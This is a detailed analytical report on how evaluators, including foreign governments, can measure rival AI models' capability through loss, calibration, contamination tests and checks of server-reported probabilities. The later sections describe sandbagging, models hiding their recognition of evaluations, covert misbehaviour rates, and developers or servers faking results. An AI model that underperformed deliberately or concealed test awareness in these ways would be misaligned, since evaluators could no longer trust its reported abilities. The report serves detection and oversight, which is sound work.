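### The acceleration of 2026

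METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

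Two indices that combine many benchmark results show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. A reasoning model's benchmark results depend on this skill, but the loss of its base model does not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

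Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct its loss curve for the larger vocabulary it introduced with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokens held 5% more code on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would then be an improvement of about 5%, though it looks like less than 1%. An uncorrected change like this would hide some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had since switched to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

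The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. The post describes this as a possible but unlikely explanation for the curve. A small test is a bigger problem for measuring one model's loss than for comparing two models. Suppose the average loss per document has a standard deviation of 0.3. A test of 100 documents then has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. Comparing two models on the same documents is more precise, as it is with test questions. If the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across documents, the standard error of the average difference is 0.005, and the test can easily detect a year's progress.

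A small sample can still be unrepresentative, and adding more documents of the same kind wouldn't correct that. OpenAI's code presumably shares libraries and habits of style with other code inside the company. If OpenAI had trained its later models on more of that other code, they would have improved at predicting the test text without improving as much at everything else.

### Anthropic's reply

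The flat part of OpenAI's curve is as important for a foreign evaluator as the steep part. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the main exception.

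In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the centre of the company's response on 4 December. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

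| Model | Loss per token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year, so 22 points is more than a year of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

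GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer test of loss because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.03 lower and its score 10 points higher. Loss therefore tracks capability when developers post-train two models in similar ways. But a loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

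Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to give developers a reason to build smaller pretrained models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. One concern is that reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well, so a model can learn to score well without doing what its developers intended. Developers could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once it was lifted.

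Kaplan proposes using three measures instead of a single limit on loss. They are a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. A foreign agency could estimate the index for a closed model by running benchmarks through an ordinary customer account, but it would have much more trouble getting its auditors into a rival's laboratory.

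Loss nevertheless has an advantage over training compute, which governments can try to estimate from a rival's chips and electricity use. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, far below outside estimates. Better methods had replaced a good deal of computing. Better pretraining methods lower a model's loss, so measuring loss would detect an improvement that counting chips would miss.

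### How far capability rises at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples cover a few models from two companies. In November 2026, Ivanov studied the question more systematically in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models with published weights. The study included every reasoning model that had both an Epoch Capabilities Index score and a published base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine Ivanov used. The remaining 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

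Ivanov measured the loss of each base model and corrected it for the tokenizer. The test texts were web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix, with three datasets of each kind, all newer than the training data of every model in the study. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula:

index = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in the index. The coefficient c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models' base models had the same loss, the model released a year later would be expected to score 6.9 points higher.

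The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it necessarily would, especially if a limit left developers with no other way to improve their models. The estimate changed little under simple variations of the method. It changed more under drastic ones, such as using only one developer's models, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

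The closed models in Kaplan's comparison improved much faster at a fixed loss. OpenAI released o3 about eleven months after GPT-4o, so the 22-point gain is more than three times Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year. This is partly because o3 reasons before answering and GPT-4o doesn't. Ivanov's study leaves out the jump that came with reasoning because all 19 of its models are reasoning models. Its rate may be a fair guide while post-training methods improve gradually, but it would be a poor guide to the next change as large as the introduction of reasoning.

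The estimate could also be biased in either direction. The test texts were newer than all the models, but the most recent models were trained on text written closer in time to the test texts. This probably lowered those models' losses slightly without making them more capable, so the study may understate the gains from post-training. Random error in the measured losses would instead inflate the estimate. Because newer models usually have lower losses, the formula would attribute some of the benefit of better pretraining to the release date.

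Another objection to OpenAI's chart is that the company's recent models may predict code better simply because they were trained on more of it. Ivanov's data help to answer this. Losses on web text, code and the miscellaneous mix rose and fell together, and the choice of text hardly affected the result, though losses on individual datasets agreed less closely. The objection is therefore weak when loss is measured on a broad mix of texts, but stronger when it is measured on a single company's code.

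### What loss alone reveals about a foreign model

An agency might learn the loss of a rival's base model but nothing about its post-training. Ivanov estimates that the same base model would score about 10 points higher with the post-training methods of July 2026 than with those of January 2025, with a range of about 7 to 13. Ten points equals roughly nine months of progress by the best open-weight models. The rival can also post-train the same base model again later, which would make an estimate from loss out of date.

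Knowing the release date helps, but much uncertainty remains. When a formula explains 90% of the variance, its typical error is about 0.32 (√(1 − 0.90)) times the standard deviation of the scores. If the 19 scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical error would be about 2.5 points. It would probably be larger for a model from a developer outside the study. Loss alone explains less than 90% of the variance, since that figure is for loss and release date together.

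A low loss is good evidence that the rival has a strong base model and could turn it into a strong finished one, even if the version it sells to the public is mediocre, but a high loss is much weaker evidence that the rival is behind. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet an agency that had seen only GPT-4o's loss and benchmark results could not have foreseen o3 from them.

If the rival has published the base model's weights, the agency can do its own post-training and test the result. This gives a better idea of what the rival could achieve than any formula based on loss, but it costs far more. Without the weights, the agency can look at what domestic developers have achieved with base models of similar loss.

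### What a cross-border comparison would need

The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published can't be used for such a comparison because each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves, not their heights. If a Chinese developer published its own curve, that would add a third scale.

Governments would need to test all the models on the same text. The text has to be secret, so that no developer can train on it. It also has to be newer than every model's training data, as in Ivanov's study, because a model may have memorised parts of anything older. If all of the text were otherwise equally hard to predict, memorising a tenth of it perfectly would lower a loss of 0.76 to 0.68, enough to move a model into OpenAI's forecast window.

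Two governments that don't trust each other could each supply half of the text and keep it secret until the test. If one government leaked its half to a domestic developer, that developer's model would do suspiciously well on that half compared with the other. Both sides would have to avoid text written with AI, since a model is likely to be better at predicting text written by its own developer's models.

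The mix of subjects and languages also affects the ranking. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that evaluators usually report one loss for text that combines many kinds of language. Their benchmark instead measures how well models fit each of 546 domains of English and code. A cross-border test would need the same kind of breakdown, with Chinese included. Suppose a Chinese model scores 0.60 bits per byte on English prose and 0.50 on Chinese, and an American model scores 0.55 and 0.58. If the two languages count equally, the Chinese model has the lower, and so better, average, at 0.55 against 0.565. If English makes up 80% of the text, the American model has the better average, at 0.556 against 0.58.

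The test has to use base models, because post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary documents. An agency that can score only the finished model would therefore tend to overestimate the base model's loss and underestimate its capability. The governments would also have to define which version counts as the base model. Developers now often train on selected text, such as mathematics and worked solutions, between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. A company that wanted its model to appear weaker could submit a version from before this stage.

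Everyone then has to calculate the score in the same way. Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but loss also depends on how much of the preceding text the model is given. A model given a program from the beginning predicts its last lines better than one given the program from the middle, because the variable names have already appeared in its input. The rules would have to fix the length of each passage and the point where scoring begins. When a new text replaced an old one, evaluators would have to score at least one old model on both to distinguish a change in the models from a change in the difficulty of the text.

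An agency can meet all these conditions on its own machines if the base model is published. If the model is closed, the agency would need scoring access to the base model, which commercial services rarely offer, and each query would disclose part of the text to the rival. The rival could instead run the test and report the result, but it might misreport the result.

### Base models built to score badly

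Even a correct measurement can mislead if a developer designs its base model to have a high loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite, however capable the model is.

An infinite loss would fool nobody, but a developer could raise the loss less obviously by training its base model to reserve 20% of the probability at every position for a token that never occurs in real text. The probability of every real token would fall to 0.8 times its former value, which would add −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then score 0.92, slightly worse than GPT-4. The real tokens' ranking by probability wouldn't change, and the developer could undo the change in loss by having its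 software ignore the extra token.

Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter, and he preferred limits on computing power. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that deliberately raising the loss on a particular dataset would be trivial. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter companies from gaming the measure. Such scrutiny would have less effect on a foreign developer acting with its own government's approval.

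An evaluator with the weights can probably catch the simpler tricks. Listing the most probable tokens at each position would reveal the reserved token. Briefly training the model further on ordinary text would also lower the loss sharply if the developer had raised it artificially, but would lower an unaltered base model's loss only slightly.

These tricks only make a model look weaker. To make its base model look stronger than it is, a developer would have to improve the model's predictions of text it has never seen, which generally requires a better model. A low loss on secret, recent text is therefore hard to fake if the evaluator computes the probabilities itself.

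## Calibration, memorised tests and deliberate underperformance

A model's token probabilities can misrepresent its abilities even when an evaluator computes them correctly. The model may be more confident than its accuracy justifies, it may have memorised the test, or it may be answering below its ability. Token probabilities usually reveal overconfidence and sometimes memorisation, but they rarely establish whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

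### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here the confidence is the probability of the model's top answer. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

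To check this, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Brier score |
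|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.183 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

This model's expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's Brier score over all 100 questions is 0.214.

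ECE and the Brier score can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the model in the table gave every answer a confidence of 0.66, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would worsen to 0.224, correctly reflecting the loss of information.

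Measuring the ECE accurately also takes many questions. With ten bins of ten questions each, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.1 by chance alone, so an agency with a small secret test can't measure calibration precisely.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that knows nothing about a subject is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 4.9% for an old five-layer image-recognition network and 16.5% for a more accurate one with 110 layers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found the same mismatch in language models when it tested five open models, including some from the Chinese Qwen3 and GLM-4 series, on everyday reasoning. The larger Qwen3 model was right 85% of the time with an ECE of 12.4%, while the GLM-4 model was right 82% of the time with an ECE of 2.5%.

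Calibration also does not affect the query-saving method described earlier, which depends on how often the model writes the correct answer.

### How post-training affects calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

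OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made its calibration much worse. Its exam scores barely changed, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. The damage was less visible on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

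*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on pretraining, which minimises prediction loss. If a model were 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions but got only 60% right, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from those answers. Pretraining therefore tends to remove such errors when the correction is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of accurate probabilities. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward depends only on correctness, and nothing else encourages variety, a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on a single correct response. The resulting certainty can carry over to new questions that the model gets wrong.

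Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and their calibration had no visible relation to their accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models, post-training by fine-tuning on example answers preserved calibration much better than post-training by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

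Calibration is less uniform when models reason. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, in that their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a modest share of the samples. Reinforcement learning tends to make models overconfident. When Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can also raise small models' confidence faster than their accuracy, but cautions that this may not hold for larger models.

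*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared several measures of confidence in models that read images as well as text. Without reasoning, token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 comparisons. With reasoning, agreement between repeated samples had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16. If this carries over to text-only models, agreement between repeated samples is a better measure of a reasoning model's confidence than token probabilities.

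Developers rarely publish calibration figures that an evaluator could compare with its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found a simple way to correct overconfidence. The evaluator takes a set of questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability, and uses that temperature for all other questions. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the model's accuracy stays the same. Adjusting this one number reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

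Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 also largely corrected the calibration of an early post-trained Anthropic chat model on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Further training on correct answers, a method Xie and colleagues describe, cut a Qwen3 model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, but it requires access to the model's weights.

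An evaluator can use the same idea to undo a flattening that a server has applied without saying so. If the server reports probabilities qᵢ, the evaluator raises each to a power k and rescales:

pᵢ = qᵢᵏ / Σⱼ qⱼᵏ

In the toy example, a temperature of 2 turned the probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Perth into 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Their squares are 0.256, 0.094 and 0.035, and dividing each square by their total recovers the original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For a multiple-choice question, the total can include only the answer letters.

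The evaluator doesn't know k, so it can only choose the value that best fits the known answers. This recovers the original probabilities only if the original model was well calibrated. Suppose a model is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2.5 to correct it, like the one Kadavath and colleagues tested. If its owner secretly applies that temperature, the model will look well calibrated. If an owner sharpens a well-calibrated base model's probabilities with a temperature of 0.4, the result will look like ordinary overconfidence from post-training. An owner could also vary the distortion from question to question, and then no single value of k would undo it.

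### What a calibration check tells a foreign evaluator

Evaluators can check calibration to see whether a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, and can often correct the figure with temperature scaling if it doesn't. This makes graded scores easier to compare between models. Without this correction, a model with sharper probabilities gets more credit on questions it answers correctly, and less on those it gets wrong, than an equally capable model with flatter probabilities.

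The check can also cast doubt on a developer's description of its model. If the developer claims to be serving a base model, but the model is badly calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, the developer may have trained it further or the server may have altered its probabilities, and calibration can't establish which. Miscalibration alone is not evidence of tampering, because ordinary post-training often makes a model overconfident. Comparing the reported probabilities with how often each token appears in the server's own samples can separate some of these cases.

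The check should use new questions. A model that has memorised a public test answers with near certainty and is nearly always right, so it will look well calibrated on that test even if it is overconfident elsewhere.

### Detecting memorised tests

Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. Contamination inflates estimates of capability. If a model has memorised 30% of a test and can solve half of the rest, it scores 65%, although it would solve only 50% of similar questions it had not memorised.

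*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) detects memorisation from the order of the questions. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no more probability than any other, but a model trained on the file may have learned that order.

The evaluator joins the questions into one text and obtains its log-probability through scoring access. It then does the same for m randomly shuffled versions and calculates

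p-value = (1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of the 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would do this only 1% of the time.

Getting a very small p-value by shuffling the whole file would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into sections, compare the model's score for each section in its published order with the average score of its shuffled versions, and test whether the differences are above zero overall. With 50 sections and 250 shuffles of each, the model has to score 12,550 texts. They found little benefit beyond about 25 shuffles per section, which would take 1,300 texts. An agency with the weights can do this easily, but sending so many rearrangements of a public benchmark to a rival's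 server would be conspicuous.

To validate the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further training runs, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

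They then checked public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions. One such result among dozens of tests could be due to chance. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on multilingual benchmarks and found signs of contamination from several of them in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

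The method raises false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered. Oren and colleagues guarded against this by also testing BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, which could not have contained the benchmarks. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the method detects a test only if the model was trained on it in its published order. Oren and colleagues designed the method for accidental contamination, and a rival that wanted to inflate its scores could probably escape detection simply by shuffling or paraphrasing the questions before training on them.

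### Newer tests for contamination

Later researchers still regard the order test as one of the more rigorous methods. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) credits the test with provable control over false positives. The paper is more critical of research on whether a model has seen one particular text, where flawed evaluations have complicated progress. A model may assign a text high probability only because the text is easy to predict.

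Comparing the model with others can correct for easy texts, but only if the comparison models are suitable. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that if some of them give unusually low scores to the whole benchmark, every other model will appear to have memorised it. The ideal comparison is a model of similar ability that can't have seen the test, but such models are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models on 11 benchmarks and found that nine of the benchmarks were older than every model's training cutoff. It concludes mainly that contamination seldom changes the ranking of models, which is reassuring for an agency that wants to know which of two models is stronger but doesn't help one that wants to know whether a model can really do a dangerous task.

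CoDeC, a method that Zawalski and colleagues published in 2025, needs no comparison model. As *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it, the evaluator scores each question twice, once alone and once after other examples:

Δ(x) = log p(x | other examples) − log p(x)

Adding examples from the same benchmark to the prompt usually makes an unfamiliar question easier to predict. If the model has memorised the question, the examples can interfere with recall and lower the question's probability. The contamination score is the share of questions whose probability falls when the examples are added. The method requires scoring access but uses far fewer queries than the order test.

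Memorised test questions are harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) scores a model's responses by their average log-probability per token, assuming that the model is more confident about questions it saw in training. Reinforcement learning probably weakens that signal. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, it raised confidence to nearly 1 and cut its variance from 0.006 to about 0.001, which leaves little variation for identifying memorised questions.

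### Signs of deliberate underperformance

A model may also score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer may have trained or instructed it to do so, or the model may have recognised that it was taking a test. If the server samples from the distribution it reports, at a temperature of 1, an evaluator will not find such a model assigning high probability to correct answers that it never gives. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 will write it 60% of the time, so it has to lower that probability to score badly.

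It might still leave a pattern among the options it does not choose. Consider three hypothetical models that all answer a four-option question wrongly:

| | Correct option | Chosen wrong option | Each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the answer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Knows it but favours a wrong option | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Knows it and avoids it | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.145 |

If a model has no information about the answers to four-option questions, the correct option would rank second in probability on about a third of the questions it gets wrong. If the correct option ranks second, or last, on nearly all of them, the model must have some information about the answers. However, the correct option also ranks second when a model that isn't deliberately underperforming narrowly misses many questions. The evaluator would need another reason to suspect deliberate underperformance,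 such as much better results on harmless questions of similar difficulty.

A model's text alone can show that it is avoiding correct answers. Someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers to avoid them, and psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory loss. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a score of 10 would be strong evidence of avoidance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small language models instructed to underperform and did not find it. The models instead favoured particular positions in the list of options. A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25% when the options are shuffled, the same as guessing.

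Token probabilities might reveal knowledge that a model's answers conceal. The evaluator could shuffle the options many times and average each option's probability, which would largely cancel out any preference for a position. If the correct option still had a higher average than the others, the model would have shown some of that knowledge. But a model that imitated a weaker one closely enough would not show this difference. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, and a 2025 result in which detection based on accuracy failed.

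A difference in calibration between subjects is another possible clue. A model that is well calibrated on history but confidently wrong about pathogens might be deliberately underperforming on pathogens. But calibration also varies widely between tasks in the ordinary course of testing. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the expected calibration error (ECE) of one small Gemma 3 model ranged from 0.154 on one multiple-choice or classification task to 0.357 on another.

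If a model decides during its reasoning to fail a question, the correct answer's probability may be close to zero by the end. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve a question from its confidence afterwards that its answer is right. An evaluator with scoring access could make a similar comparison. If a model gave correct answers an average probability of 0.6 without reasoning, but got only 20% of the same questions right after reasoning, the evaluator should find out why. The reasoning might explain the drop, if the developer shows it.

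Even a model's visible reasoning may not show that it has recognised a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of recognising an evaluation without mentioning it in 6.5% of cases, and mentioned the evaluation in only 0.8%. Recognising a test can also change behaviour. When researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment didn't measure hidden ability, but a model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform on it.

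Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore wants outside evaluators to get the model's raw reasoning and internal activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Its minimum requirements do not include log-probabilities, although the EU's Code of Practice includes logits in the access that developers should give their own evaluators where appropriate. *Below-Chance Blindness* also cites a 2024 study that recovered hidden abilities by injecting noise into a model. A foreign agency can try most of these methods only on models whose weights are published.

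## What a dishonest server can and cannot fake

An evaluator who runs a model on its own machines can trust the probabilities it reads. On a rival's server, the operator chooses, for each token, which distribution to draw from and which to report. An honest operator uses the model's own distribution for both, but a dishonest one can substitute another for either or both, on all queries or only some.

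Most research on this kind of dishonesty concerns hosting companies that charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a host could escape detection, for example by compressing the model, mixing in some answers from the genuine one or returning less information. A state that wants to avoid scrutiny may prefer to pass off a strong model as a weak one, and could use many of the same methods.

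### Four kinds of falsification

The operator can change the reported probabilities without changing the text. The toy model from earlier would still write "Canberra" two-thirds of the time while the interface reported a probability of 0.3. Customers who read only the text would notice nothing, so the operator would lose no business. By changing the probabilities, the operator can set graded scores, estimates of rare behaviours and prediction loss to any value it likes. Success rates counted from the text would still be correct.

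The operator can also apply an undisclosed temperature to both the sampling and the reported probabilities. Suppose each token of a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and only one alternative. A temperature of 2 lowers 0.9 to 0.75, and the chance of producing the exact answer falls from 35% to 6%. This flattening also makes rare tokens look more common. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and hides rare tokens, reducing a probability of 0.1% to about one in a million. Either change usually raises prediction loss, although flattening an overconfident model can lower it. Temperature scaling can reverse the change only if the original model was well calibrated.

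Strong flattening is hard to hide. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens. At a temperature of 2, those 100,000 tokens would together get 97% of the probability, and the output would be nonsense. An operator who wants readable text has to use a mild temperature or flatten only the probabilities of the leading tokens.

A more selective operator falsifies results only on questions it recognises as tests. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares each prompt with known benchmarks and sends the matches to a different model, whose log-probabilities it can store in advance or generate on demand. A rival hiding a strong model would send the matches to a weak one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of host: those that substitute a model without inspecting the traffic, those that filter out known audit prompts,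 and those that imitate the expected answers to any prompt. Secret questions protect against a filter that looks for published benchmarks, but not against one that looks for a subject, such as pathogens.

Finally, the operator can consistently understate capability by running a weaker model throughout and taking both the text and the reported probabilities from it. Every measurement is then correct for the weaker model, not for the model being assessed.

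| Falsification | Graded scores | Estimates of rare behaviours | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reports, honest text | Any value | Any value | Any value |
| Text and reports both flattened | Too low where the model is confident and right | Usually too high | Usually too high |
| False values on recognised tests | Wrong on those tests | Wrong on familiar prompts | Correct on secret, ordinary-looking text |
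| Weaker model throughout | Correct for the weaker model | Correct for the weaker model | Correct for the weaker model |

### Comparing samples with the report

An operator who alters the reported probabilities but not the generated text leaves evidence in that text. A token reported with probability 0.75 should appear in about 75% of draws. The evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the token appears, without a copy of the model.

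Take a token with a true probability of 0.9 and one alternative. The operator samples honestly but reports the distribution at a temperature of 2, so the interface shows 0.75. Let p be the true probability and r the reported one. The number of draws needed to expose the difference is about

n = [ (z_α/2 × √(r(1 − r)) + z_β × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − r) ]²

At the 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The numerator is 1.96 × 0.433 + 0.84 × 0.3 = 1.10. Dividing it by 0.15 gives 7.34, and squaring that gives about 54 draws. In 54 draws, the token would appear about 40 times if the report were true, but it will actually appear about 49 times. A smaller lie takes more draws to expose, so if the operator reports 0.85 instead of 0.75, the evaluator needs about 363.

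Lies about rare tokens are the easiest to hide. If a token has a probability of one in 1,000 and the server reports one in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 draws to detect the lie. If the probability is one in a million and the server reports one in ten million, the evaluator needs about three million draws.

A rare string's reported probability is easier to check when each token is common. In the earlier 12-token example, each token had a probability of 0.3. If the server reports 0.2 for each, the string appears 130 times less likely than it is. The evaluator could not sample the whole string often enough to notice. But if the interface lets the evaluator write the start of the reply, it can test each token separately with about 137 samples, or roughly 1,650 in all. This doesn't help when the string is rare because of a single token, such as the first word of a reply that the model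 nearly always refuses to give.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as the temperature settings and discarded tokens mentioned earlier. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that small numerical differences between runs can change a model's output even when the settings are identical. Any comparison therefore needs some tolerance, and an operator could hide a small lie within it.

### Checking whole texts

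Asking one question 54 times is conspicuous. The evaluator can instead spread the check over a single long text, using the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its reported probability. The average surprise you would expect from a distribution is its entropy. If the reports are true, the average surprise of a generated text should therefore be close to the average entropy of the reported distributions:

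−(1/N) × Σₜ ln rₜ(yₜ) ≈ (1/N) × Σₜ H(rₜ)

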